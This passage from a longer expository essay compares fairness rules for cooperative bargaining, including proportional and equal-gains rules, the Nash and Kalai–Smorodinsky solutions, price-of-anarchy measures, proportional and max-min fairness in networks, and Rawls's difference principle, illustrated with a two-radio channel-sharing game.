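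### The zero and the unit

Each line depends on a different aspect of how we measure payoffs. Suppose we rescale only player 2's payoffs, apply each rule, and then convert the results back to the original scale.

| Change to player 2's scale | Proportional rule | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.71, 5.14) | (2.67, 4.67) |
| Use a unit half as large, so every number doubles | (1.71, 5.14) | (3.5, 4.25) |
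| Subtract 1 from every payoff | (2, 5) | (2.67, 4.67) |

The proportional rule compares each player's payoff with their own equilibrium payoff, so it works even if one player counts megabits and the other dollars, provided that zero is meaningful for both. If the zeros are arbitrary, the result is too. Moving player 2's zero up towards 3 brings the outcome as close as we like to (6, 3), and moving player 1's zero up towards 1 brings it close to (1, 5.5). Nash's choice of zero, the point of no cooperation, would turn the equilibrium into (0, 0), which does not define a ray.

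By contrast, equal gains require the players' units to be comparable, but not their zeros, which cancel out. Changing the size of player 2's unit can move the outcome anywhere between (6, 3) and (1, 5.5). If we measure each player's payoff as a multiple of their own equilibrium payoff, a gain of one unit is a 100% gain for either player, so equal gains become the proportional rule.

Megabits have a natural zero and a common unit, so both rules can be used in the radio game. With money, the right zero is less clear. The shopkeepers who earn $1,000 and $3,000 might be counting their income after paying $2,000 each in rent. Before rent they earn $3,000 and $5,000, and the second shopkeeper's proportional share of any gain falls from 75% to 62.5%. Splitting gains equally avoids that dispute, but it treats a dollar as equally important to both shopkeepers. If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern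 utilities, which have neither a natural zero nor a common unit, neither rule can be applied without more information. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

### Two servers, and an inequality caused by waste

Inoie tests proportional fairness on a problem where the players' payoffs are response times, so lower numbers are better. Two users each have a server with its own stream of incoming jobs. Each can forward jobs to the other's server, which adds a fixed delay. The fairness line runs from the equilibrium towards zero, and moving along it shortens both response times by the same percentage. Measuring speed instead (one divided by the response time) would lead to the same outcome.

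In one of Inoie's cases, jobs arrive at rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the servers can process 1.5 and 2 jobs per unit of time, and forwarding a job takes 0.35 units. These parameters give an equilibrium in which the users forward jobs in both directions and have response times of about 1.28 and 1.15. Forwarding in both directions is wasteful because the jobs spend time in transit, while the two flows partly cancel each other's effect on the servers' loads. At the proportionally fair point, only user 1 forwards jobs, and both users' response times fall by about 4%, to 1.23 and 1.10.

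Minimising the plain sum of the response times instead cuts user 2's response time by 14%, to 0.99, and leaves user 1's about 0.1% higher than at the equilibrium. To reach the proportional point by minimising a weighted sum, Inoie had to put roughly 93% of the weight on user 1.

Another of Inoie's cases is harder for the rule. Jobs arrive at rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the servers can process them at rates of 1 and 1.2, and forwarding a job takes 3 units of time. If both users kept their own jobs, each would have a response time of 3.33. They forward jobs anyway, because doing so shortens the queue for the jobs they keep. At equilibrium, their response times are about 4.47 and 4.18.

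The proportional rule cuts both by 22%, to about 3.48 and 3.25. To preserve the ratio, user 2 must keep sending a few jobs to user 1's server. User 1 does better than at the equilibrium but worse than if neither user forwarded any jobs. Giving both users equal gains does not help, since it leads to about 3.52 and 3.23.

User 1 can reasonably complain that the users would have had equal response times without forwarding, and that the inequality comes from the wasteful forwarding their agreement is supposed to end. Stopping all forwarding is Pareto optimal and would improve on the equilibrium for both users, by 25% and 20%. It therefore counts as fair in the broader sense of Kameda and colleagues, even though it is not proportional to the equilibrium. Their argument from fair competition is a stronger reason to require an improvement for everyone than to preserve the exact ratio.

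### When the line misses the frontier

A proportional outcome on the frontier does not always exist. Kameda and Li (2005) found cases without one in numerical studies of distributed computer systems, described in *Pareto非効率の程度を表す指標の研究*, a Japanese project report on measuring Pareto inefficiency. Two changes to the radio game show how this can happen.

Suppose first that the players have to use a schedule that repeats every four slots. The efficient schedules give payoffs of (0, 6), (3, 4.5), (6, 3), (9, 1.5) and (12, 0), and none of these is on the ray through (1, 3). An efficient seven-slot schedule would give payoffs on the ray, but the equipment might not allow it.

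Kameda and colleagues deal with such cases by looking for the Pareto-optimal outcome closest to proportional to the equilibrium, and they give conditions under which it exists. One of several ways to define closeness is to divide each player's new payoff by their equilibrium payoff and make the smaller ratio as large as possible. At (3, 4.5) the ratios are 3 and 1.5, so the smaller is 1.5. At (6, 3) the smaller ratio is 1, and the other schedules leave someone worse off than at the equilibrium. The players would therefore choose (3, 4.5).

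*Inferiority Based Measuring Technical Inefficiency of Production* (Kameda, 2020) uses the same smallest ratio for firms, with quantities of output in place of payoffs. Maximising the smallest ratio leads to an efficient point even when following the ray does not, and the two methods agree when the ray meets the frontier.

The other change to the radio game is to give player 2 only 4 megabits per second of data to send on average. The equilibrium is still (1, 3), but the payoff set now has a flat top at u2 = 4, and the frontier runs from (4, 4) to (12, 0). The ray meets the flat top at (1.33, 4), and the equal-gains line meets it at (2, 4). No outcome is better for both players than either of these points, but (4, 4) is better for player 1 and gives player 2 the same payoff.

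The smallest ratio is 4/3 everywhere from (1.33, 4) to (4, 4), so maximising it does not pick out a single outcome. A sensible tie-break is to give player 1 the leftover slots, which leads to (4, 4). The players' gains are then very unequal, but it would be odd to leave slots unused to prevent that.

This repair can leave a player worse off when the limit disappears. Suppose player 2 later finds more data to send, which removes the limit. The equal-gains line then reaches the ordinary frontier at (2.67, 4.67), so player 1 falls from 4 to 2.67 even though every old agreement is still possible. Without the repair, the players would have moved from (2, 4) to (2.67, 4.67), and both would have gained. The equal-gains rule can therefore provide full efficiency under the limit or a guarantee that nobody loses when it disappears, but not both.

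*How to measure efficiency?* (Legrand and Touati, 2007) proves a broader version of this conflict for rules that select one outcome from every possible payoff set. If the only possible outcome is (0, 1), the rule must select it, and likewise for (1, 0). When the set contains both outcomes and the straight line between them, the rule would have to select at least (1, 1) for neither player to lose compared with either case, which is impossible. Kalai's solutions escape this result because they assume that players can throw payoff away and sometimes stop at a point like (2, 4).

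Being able to throw payoff away also helps ensure that the projected point exists. Kameda notes that if firms can always waste inputs and outputs, the ray reaches a point where no change can improve every quantity at once. For that point to be fully Pareto optimal, the frontier must also have no flat top or vertical side where the ray meets it. The original radio game satisfies both conditions, since its frontier slopes all the way from (0, 6) to (12, 0).

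### The projection as a yardstick

The factor by which the proportional rule raises everyone's payoff also measures how inefficient the equilibrium is. A more common measure is the price of anarchy, the largest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the radio game it is 12/4 = 3.

A high price of anarchy sometimes means that everybody could do much better. Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026), in *Cities at Play*, describe a city with two neighbourhoods that are pleasant when half full and unpleasant when crowded or empty. One is slightly more attractive than the other, so everyone lives there at the only equilibrium. If the difference in attractiveness is 0.02, each resident gets a payoff of 0.02 at the equilibrium. If the population divided equally, half would get 1 and half would get 1.02. The price of anarchy is therefore 50.5, and every resident's payoff could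 be at least 50 times as high.

The radio game has a price of anarchy of 3, but cooperation cannot triple both players' payoffs. Tripling both would give (3, 9), which is far outside the payoff set. The maximum total of 12 comes from (12, 0), which leaves player 2 worse off than at the equilibrium.

| Comparison with the equilibrium | Outcome | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | (12, 0) | 3 |
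| Largest total that leaves neither player worse off | (6, 3) | 2.25 |
| Largest increase that both players can have at once | (1.71, 5.14) | 1.71 |

In *Magnitude of inefficiency*, Kameda (2021) argues that the price of anarchy cannot always measure Pareto inefficiency, and proposes measures based on how much everyone can improve together. When an equilibrium is proportional to a Pareto-optimal outcome, these measures equal the constant of proportionality, which is 12/7 in the radio game.

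Legrand and Touati make a similar criticism by applying the price of anarchy to outcomes that are already on the frontier. In their example, one user gets *M* times as much from a resource as each of the others. With three users and *M* = 100, the largest total is 100, and it all goes to the most productive user. Maximising the product of the payoffs produces a total of 34, so the price of anarchy is about 2.9. Giving everybody the same payoff produces a total of about 1.5, which raises it to 67. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, and they score badly only because they don't maximise the total. Someone who rejects that goal has no reason to call either of them inefficient.

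Legrand and Touati discuss an alternative, the selfishness degradation factor. To calculate it for an outcome, we compare that outcome with every possible alternative. For each alternative, we divide each player's payoff there by their payoff in the original outcome and keep the smallest ratio. The factor is the largest of these smallest ratios. It is 12/7 for the radio game's equilibrium and 1 for any point on the game's frontier. If we instead divide the largest total by the total at the proportional point, we get 1.75, even though no payoff is wasted there.

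Like the proportional rule, the factor needs a meaningful zero. It can also leave out waste whose removal would benefit only some players. When player 2 has only 4 megabits per second to send, the factor at the equilibrium is 4/3, because player 2 can gain at most a third. Yet player 1 could have four times as much without making player 2 worse off.

Legrand and Touati therefore propose measuring the distance to the frontier. Their measure is the smallest factor such that moving to some Pareto-optimal outcome would raise or lower each player's current payoff by at most that factor. In the original radio game it is again 12/7. With the limit on player 2's data it is 4, because the nearest efficient outcome is (4, 4) and player 1 currently gets 1.

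## The case for axiomatic bargaining solutions

Both fairness lines begin with a judgement about how the players' gains should compare. Another approach is to begin with general properties that any fair rule ought to have, called axioms, and work out which rules have all of them. Sometimes only one rule does. Accepting the axioms then means accepting that rule, so anyone who dislikes its results has to say which axiom is wrong.

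Nash applied this method to bargaining in 1950. He wanted to know how much two rational, equally skilled bargainers should each expect from an agreement, and he also called the answer a "fair bargain". But we can often predict a bargain without thinking it fair, and some of the axioms are more convincing as assumptions about bargainers than as principles of fairness. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes a second, purely behavioural approach, which models the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game.

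### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

Let *S* be the payoff set, *d* the disagreement point and f(S, d) the outcome that a rule selects. Nash's solution rests on four conditions:

1. Efficiency. The rule never selects an outcome if another one is better for both players. In symbols, if *x* and *y* are in *S*, with y1 > x1 and y2 > x2, then f(S, d) ≠ x.
2. Symmetry. If the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs. In symbols, if d1 = d2, and (b, a) is in *S* whenever (a, b) is, then f1(S, d) = f2(S, d).
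3. Scale invariance. Changing a player's unit or zero changes the numbers but not the agreement. If we replace each ui by ai·ui + bi, with ai > 0, the selected payoffs change by the same formula.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some agreements become impossible, but the selected one is still possible, the rule still selects it. In symbols, if *S* is part of *T* and f(T, d) is in *S*, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

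Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about bargaining, since the third follows from treating payoffs as utilities with arbitrary scales. Exactly one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that leave neither player worse off than at the disagreement point, it selects the one that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

the product of the players' gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution.

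In the radio game, if player 2 gains *g* over the equilibrium payoffs (1, 3), player 1 gains 5 − 2*g*. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, *g*(5 − 2*g*), so *g* = 1.25 and the payoffs are (3.5, 4.25). Once both players have matched their equilibrium payoffs, five slots in twelve are spare, and the Nash solution gives each player half of them.

None of the axioms involves multiplication, so it may be surprising that they lead to a product. In the radio game, the first three are almost enough to determine the solution. The individually rational outcomes form a triangle with corners (1, 3), (6, 3) and (1, 5.5). Scale invariance lets us measure payoffs from the equilibrium in new units, say 2.5 megabits for player 1 and 1.25 for player 2. The corners become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the players' positions are now interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency they each get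 1, or gains of 2.5 and 1.25 in the old units.

A curved or kinked frontier requires the fourth axiom. Nash picks units in which the outcome with the largest product has gains of (1, 1). No possible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would allow a small move towards it from (1, 1), which would raise the product above 1. The payoff set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set that stops at the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set. The real payoff set also contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is the answer there too.

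### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with a monotonicity condition, which also leads to a single rule. Roughly, the condition is that a player should not lose when their own options improve. More exactly, suppose that two payoff sets have the same disagreement point and the same highest payoff for player 1, and that for every payoff to player 1, the most player 2 can get is at least as high in the second set as in the first. Then the rule must give player 2 at least as much in the second set. The same holds with the players swapped.

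The resulting rule uses the largest gain each player could have without pushing the other below the disagreement point. In the radio game, player 1 could rise from 1 to 6 and player 2 from 3 to 5.5. We mark the point (6, 5.5), which the players cannot reach, and draw a line to it from (1, 3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is where this line meets the frontier. If mi is player *i*'s highest payoff in this sense, the solution satisfies

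(u1 − d1)/(m1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(m2 − d2),

so each player gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

The proof uses scales on which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each player's largest gain is 1. Let (*t*, *t*) be the point where the diagonal meets the frontier. The smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (*t*, *t*) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so the rule selects (*t*, *t*) from it. The full payoff set contains this smaller set and has the same highest payoff for each player, so by monotonicity each player must get at least *t*. Since (*t*, *t*) is efficient, neither can get more.

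In the radio game the line meets the frontier halfway along, at (3.5, 4.25), which is also the Nash solution. The two solutions agree because the frontier is straight. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a rule "standard" if it satisfies the first three axioms, and notes that every standard rule gives the same kind of answer on a triangle. With two players and a straight frontier, each player gets half of their largest possible gain.

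### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

The two solutions give different outcomes once the frontier has a corner. Suppose that player 1 has only 4 megabits per second of data to send on average. Its largest possible gain falls from 5 to 3, while player 2's stays at 2.5. The Nash solution remains (3.5, 4.25), because that agreement is still possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky line now runs from (1, 3) to (4, 5.5) and meets the frontier at (2.875, 4.5625), where each player gets five eighths of their largest possible gain.

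| Limit on player 1's payoff | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.5, 4.25) | (3.5, 4.25) |
| 4 | (3.5, 4.25) | (2.875, 4.5625) |
| 3.5 | (3.5, 4.25) | (2.67, 4.67) |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (1.83, 5.08) |

As the limit falls, the Nash solution leaves player 1's share unchanged until the limit reaches 3.5, then gives player 1 everything it can use. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts to reduce player 1's share once the limit drops below 6, even though that share was only 3.5 to begin with.

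Nash defended his axiom by imagining that the players first settle on a fair bargain from the larger set. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue the agreements missing from the smaller set, since they weren't going to choose them. That promise leaves them in the same situation as if those agreements had never existed. If 3.5 was fair when player 1 could have asked for 6, it is hard to see why it would be unfair when player 1 can ask for only 4.

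The reply is that the unused agreements were part of the reason for choosing 3.5. In the original game, (3.5, 4.25) was halfway between each player's best outcome. With the limit at 4, the same agreement gives player 1 83% of its largest gain and player 2 only 50%. Player 2 can fairly say that the old compromise took account of a demand that player 1 can no longer make.

I would be easy to dismiss that reply if unused options never mattered to fairness, but they often do.

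A mediator who splits the difference between two claims relies on both of them, although neither side gets what it claimed. But such a rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. Player 1 gains by hiding its limit of 4 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but not under the Nash solution.

The Nash solution has its own awkward cases. Suppose that two people get nothing without an agreement, and that they can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and any mixture of these. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (75, 75). Now suppose (100, 70) also becomes possible. For any given payoff to player 1, player 2 can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), where the product of the payoffs is 7,000 rather than 5,625, and player 2 loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (76.9, 76.9), and both gain. A defender of the Nash solution can answer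 that it is not obviously unfair for player 2 to give up 5 so that player 1 can have 25 more.

No bargaining solution satisfies both axioms along with the first three. As Rachmilevitch explains, the Nash solution is the only standard rule that is independent of irrelevant alternatives, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only standard rule that is monotonic. The equal-gains rule has both properties, but it is not scale invariant.

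| Rule | Unaffected by units | Unaffected by zeros | Ignores unused agreements | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | no | yes | yes | no |
| Same proportions as the equilibrium | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal gains | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | no | yes |

Monotonicity in this table guarantees only that the player whose options improve will not lose. When player 1's limit of 4 is removed, player 2's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 4.5625 to 4.25, although every old agreement is still available. Equal gains would give (2.67, 4.67) in both cases.

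### What it costs to ignore the scale

Changing the zero point of a player's payoff scale doesn't affect either bargaining solution, because both use only gains over the disagreement payoff, and the added constant cancels in the subtraction. Changing the unit multiplies that player's gains by a constant. This multiplies every product of gains by the same constant, so the largest product stays largest. It also leaves each player's gain the same fraction of their largest gain.

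Nash's own example shows how maximising the product of the gains differs from maximising their sum. Bill and Jack can barter nine goods, and Nash assigns each person a utility for each good, stressing that the scales are arbitrary. The product is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which is a larger total (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56 against 60). If all of Jack's utilities are tripled, the trade that includes the ball has the larger total, 27 against 26, and it still has the larger product.

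The players' utilities can be rescaled so that the same outcome maximises the product of their gains, maximises the sum and makes the gains equal. If we multiply Jack's numbers by 2.4, he and Bill both gain 12 from the trade, and no other trade has a larger total. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, credits Harsanyi and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with the general result that only the Nash solution gives both the largest total and equal gains under some rescaling of the utilities. In the radio game, that rescaling doubles player 2's payoff.

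Whether scale invariance is desirable depends on what the utilities represent. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a central split in bargaining theory on this point. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning of their own, while the sum-maximising and equal-gains rules treat them as measuring something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

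Suppose that better equipment multiplies all of player 1's payoffs by ten, so the equilibrium becomes (10, 3) and player 1 gets 120 from a clear channel. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still give player 1 seven slots in every 24, and the payoffs are (35, 4.25). This would be right if the payoffs were utilities on an arbitrary scale, because only the unit would have changed. But the payoffs are in megabits, so player 1 really is sending ten times as much data, and neither solution can take that into account. Giving both players equal gains over the equilibrium would result in payoffs of about (12.4, 5.4).

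Using utilities instead of quantities also lets attitudes to risk affect the division. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. One person's utility equals the number of dollars they receive. The other person is more cautious, and their utility equals the square root of the number of dollars they receive. The Nash solution gives the cautious person about $33, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about $38. This is plausible as a prediction, since people who fear ending up with nothing tend to settle for less. It is harder to defend as fair, especially if the person is cautious because they are poor.

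### More than two players

The product extends easily to any number of players. Network engineers usually measure it from zero instead of from an equilibrium, and call the outcome that maximises it proportionally fair. Despite the similar name, this differs from the "Nash proportionately fair" outcome of Kameda and colleagues, which keeps payoffs in the same ratio as at the equilibrium.

The name comes from a test that uses percentages. An outcome *x* is proportionally fair if, for every other possible outcome *y*,

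(y1 − x1)/x1 + … + (yn − xn)/xn ≤ 0.

In other words, no change produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. This test is equivalent to maximising the product of the payoffs, because that also maximises the sum of their logarithms, and a small change in the logarithm of a payoff is a percentage change in the payoff.

For example, take two links in a row, each with a capacity of 12 megabits per second. One long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one link each. The total rate is highest when the long connection gets nothing and the short ones get 12 each. The proportionally fair rates are 4 for the long connection and 8 for each short one. Cutting off the long connection would lower its rate by 100% and raise each short one's by 50%. These percentage changes add up to zero, so proportional fairness does not favour the change. The long connection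 gets a lower rate because it uses capacity on both links, but its rate is always above zero.

In the radio game, the proportionally fair outcome splits the slots equally and gives payoffs of (6, 3), so player 2 does no better than at the equilibrium. Measuring gains from the equilibrium payoffs (1, 3) instead gives (3.5, 4.25), so the outcome depends heavily on the starting point.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a repair when there are more than two players. Suppose that players 1 and 2 share a channel while player 3 has a separate one, and that all three would get nothing without an agreement. Players 1 and 2 can each get half of their largest gain. A rule requiring equal fractions would limit player 3 to half as well and waste the rest of its channel. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to avoid this. The extended rule puts everyone's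 gains on a common scale, then makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives player 3 its whole channel. Imai also weakens Nash's fourth axiom instead of dropping it, requiring only that removing unused agreements makes no difference to the outcome when the players' highest possible payoffs stay the same.

### Bargaining between transmitters

Wireless engineers took up these solutions in the 2000s because interference creates problems like the one in the radio game. Many of their models concern the MISO (multiple-input, single-output) interference channel, where each transmitter has several antennas and each receiver has one. A transmitter can use beamforming, which means adjusting the signals from its antennas to strengthen its overall signal in some directions and weaken it in others.

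Selfish beamforming is wasteful, as a simple example shows. Suppose two transmitters each have power *P*, the background noise is 1, and a beam aimed straight at a transmitter's own receiver delivers *P* there and *P*/2 to the other receiver. A beam shaped to avoid the other receiver completely delivers *P*/2 to the transmitter's own. Aiming straight is a dominant strategy, since it strengthens a transmitter's own signal whatever the other does. With *P* = 10, each transmitter then achieves about 1.4 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, but each would achieve about 2.6 if both avoided the other's receiver. With *P* = 100, the figures are about 1.6 and 5.7. More power hardly helps at the equilibrium because it strengthens the interference along with the signal.

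In 2008 Larsson and Jorswieck compared competition with cooperation between two wireless operators.

Nokleby and Swindlehurst (2009), in *Bargaining and the MISO Interference Channel*, observed that most detailed work had covered only two users. They gave an algorithm that finds the best Kalai–Smorodinsky beams for any number of users. Letting users take turns as well as shape their beams made the problem harder, and their method could then guarantee only a local optimum. When interference was strong, the flexibility of taking turns made up for the lack of a global guarantee. Adjusting power also brought worthwhile gains when there were more transmitter–receiver pairs than antennas on each transmitter. In that case, a transmitter generally has too few antennas to avoid interfering with all the other receivers.

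Symmetry looks less appealing when some users need more than others. *Alternative bargaining solutions for the interference channel* (2009) considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a generalised Nash solution as rules for sharing spectrum among such users.

 

That paper uses a generalised Nash solution, which raises each player's gain to a chosen power before multiplying. A higher power gives a player a larger share. In the radio game, powers of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 give player 2 two thirds of the spare slots. The result is (2.67, 4.67), the same as when the players' gains are equal.

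These calculations assume that somebody knows every user's payoffs. *Bargaining and beamforming in interference channels* (Mochaourab, Jorswieck and colleagues, 2010) proposed a decentralised alternative that starts from the Nash equilibrium. At each stage, every user proposes a strategy, and the others accept any proposal that raises their own payoff. If somebody refuses, the users make new proposals. Nobody has to accept a loss, but a process like this does not by itself ensure that the gains are equal in any particular sense.

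### Efficiency and equality in the product

Rachmilevitch argues that the Nash solution is closer to maximising the sum of payoffs than to equalising them, even though the product it maximises is small whenever either player's gain is small. With two players, the solution always lies on the frontier between the outcome with the largest sum and the outcome with equal payoffs, both measured from the disagreement point. Rachmilevitch rescales the payoffs so that each player's largest gain is 1, and defines a midpoint as the outcome that maximises the average of the sum and the smaller payoff. The Nash solution always lies between this midpoint and the outcome with the largest sum.

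In the radio game with player 1 limited to 4, for example, the sum of the players' gains, each measured as a fraction of that player's largest gain, is highest at (4, 4), where player 1 has 100% and player 2 has 40%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players 62.5%. The Nash solution lies between these two points, giving player 1 83% and player 2 50%. Without the limit, every point on the frontier has the same sum on this scale, so maximising the sum does not conflict with either solution.

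In 2023 Rachmilevitch qualified the claim, using a different midpoint for two people who divide a pie of size 1. Under this definition, the answer depends on the ratio of marginal utility to utility, which is the same for both people at the Nash solution. The solution is closer to the largest sum if the ratio is below 1 and closer to equality if it is above 1. For utilities of *x*^*a* and *x*^*b*, with *a* and *b* different and both between 0 and 1, the ratio is *a* + *b*. With nearly linear utilities, such as *x*^0.9 and *x*^0.8, the solution is therefore closer to equality. But marginal utility depends on how we measure the pie. If we measured it as 100 percentage points instead of 1, the ratio would be a hundred times smaller and the same division would count as closer to the largest sum, so the test is little help in judging whether the product is biased.

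With three players, maximising the product of payoffs can give one player more than either maximising the sum or equalising payoffs would. Suppose that three radios, players 1 to 3, have clear-channel payoffs of 12, 6 and 1, divide the slots between them, and get nothing without an agreement. The sum is largest at (12, 0, 0), and equal payoffs would be (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The Nash solution gives each radio a third of the slots, for payoffs of (4, 2, 0.33). Player 2 does best under the Nash solution because maximising the sum gives all the slots to player 1, and equalising payoffs gives most of them to player 3.

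The compromise between efficiency and equality is still principled for two players. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* requires that, when new agreements become possible, the worse-off player's payoff may fall only if the total rises, and the total may fall only if the worse-off player's payoff rises. The move from (75, 75) to (100, 70) meets this requirement, because the smaller payoff falls by 5 and the total rises by 20. For two players, only the Nash solution satisfies this requirement together with other standard axioms, but for three or more, no rule satisfies them all.

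The Nash solution also guarantees each of two players at least half of their largest possible gain. This gives them some protection against a one-sided outcome, even if the division is less equal than they would like.

### An equal say

A different objection is that a fair division of payoffs does not guarantee people a fair share of the decisions. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) illustrate this in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* with two children who both prefer the front seat of a car, then the back right, then the back left. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, they may be about equally satisfied, but only one of them ever gets the front seat.

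The paper studies multi-armed bandits, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A group repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and each choice gives every member a reward, which may differ from person to person. A policy sets the probability of choosing each arm. Caiata and colleagues call a policy for *N* members procedurally fair if one can divide its probability into *N* equal shares, one per member, and assign each share to that member's favourite arms.

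Maximising the product of rewards does not ensure this. Suppose arm 1 gives the two members rewards of (1, 0) and arm 2 gives them (0.99, 1). If the group chooses arm 2 with probability *p*, the product is *p* − 0.01*p*², which is largest at *p* = 1, so the group never chooses arm 1, member 1's favourite.

This proves the point, but it also shows how much an equal say can reduce the total reward. Choosing each arm half the time would raise member 1's average reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cut member 2's from 1 to 0.5. Most people in member 1's position would probably give up their turn. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake and do not think a good second choice makes up for the lack of it.

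In the two-arm example, giving members an equal say achieves only 75% of the largest possible total, but the average loss was much smaller in the researchers' simulations. Across 7,776 artificial cases with two to ten members and two to ten arms, procedurally fair policies achieved 97% of the largest total. They scored 1 for equal say, which is perfect, while the product rule scored 0.82 and maximising the sum scored 0.78. In an example based on the rankings of 50 real voters, the product rule scored 0.76, and the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the largest total. The 97% and 90% figures depend on how the researchers turned rankings into rewards.

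In the radio game, each player's favourite outcome is to have the channel to itself. An equal say therefore means an equal split of the slots, with payoffs of (6, 3), and player 1 gets the entire gain over the equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution gives player 2 a share of the gain, but only by assigning it 17 of the 24 slots.

The conflict arises partly because Caiata and colleagues multiply rewards measured from zero, while the Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains over a disagreement point. If each member of the group would decide half the time without an agreement, the disagreement point in the two-arm example is (0.995, 0.5). Any increase in the use of arm 2 would then make member 1 worse off, so the Nash bargaining solution would keep the equal division of decisions.

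## The case for protecting the worst-off, and the scale between that and the sum

Splitting the slots equally gives payoffs of (6, 3), so player 2 gets half as much data through as player 1. Anyone who judges fairness by what people end up with, rather than by their share of the slots, may want to do more for player 2. The strictest version of this view is to judge each outcome by the payoff of whoever has least. In the radio game, this rule selects (4, 4), because every other point on the frontier leaves one player with less than 4.

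### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) makes the best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off. The book is about how a society should arrange its main institutions. Under its difference principle, better-off people may have higher expectations only as part of a scheme that improves those of the least advantaged.

The argument for protecting the worst-off is partly about luck. Most people think it is unfair for someone's income to depend on their parents' class. Rawls sees no more reason to let it depend on natural talent, which is also a matter of luck.

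He then asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, talents or aims, a situation he calls the original position. Nobody could reasonably expect more than an equal share or agree to less, so the obvious first choice is equality. But people would have no reason to reject an inequality that made everybody better off. For example, higher rewards for entrepreneurs might lead to investment that improves the prospects of unskilled workers. Because the parties start from an equal division, those who gain least from a departure "have, so to speak, a veto" over it.

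Harsanyi also imagined a choice made in ignorance, but his chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and lacks only the knowledge of which person they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Such a chooser can read the radio game's payoff table, whereas Rawls's parties would not know that there was one. Rawls wanted them to know less because desires can result from injustice, as racial prejudice does in a segregated society. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the two men disagreed about moral ideals more than about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent impersonality, while Rawls's model without probabilities represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

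The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Harsanyi objected that someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor guide. He thinks it makes sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and risk intolerable results if they choose otherwise.

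The last of these conditions fails if a society guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income before maximising average utility, because nobody in it risks anything intolerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls came to accept that maximin alone could not justify the difference principle over this alternative, and relied mainly on reciprocity instead. Under the difference principle, the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off, whereas the alternative allows this once everyone has the minimum. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, also appeals to reciprocity, but of a more personal kind than Rawls would accept.

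Rawls also expected endless argument about the size of the guaranteed minimum. The difference principle avoids the argument by making the minimum as high as possible.

### Max-min fairness, step by step

The smallest payoff does not always settle which outcome is best, because several outcomes may share it. Max-min fairness therefore compares two outcomes in order:

1. Compare the smallest payoff in each outcome, and prefer the outcome where it is larger.
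2. If they are equal, compare the second-smallest payoffs.
3. If those are equal too, go on to the third-smallest, and so on up to the largest.

In the earlier example of two network links in a row, one long connection crosses both links and each link also carries a short connection. If the second link's capacity is 20 megabits per second instead of 12, two connections still share the smaller link, so the lowest rate cannot exceed 6. Rates of (6, 6, 6) and (6, 6, 14) tie at the first two steps, and the third step selects (6, 6, 14). In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) call rates max-min fair if no connection's rate can rise without lowering another rate that is equal or smaller. This test gives the same answer.

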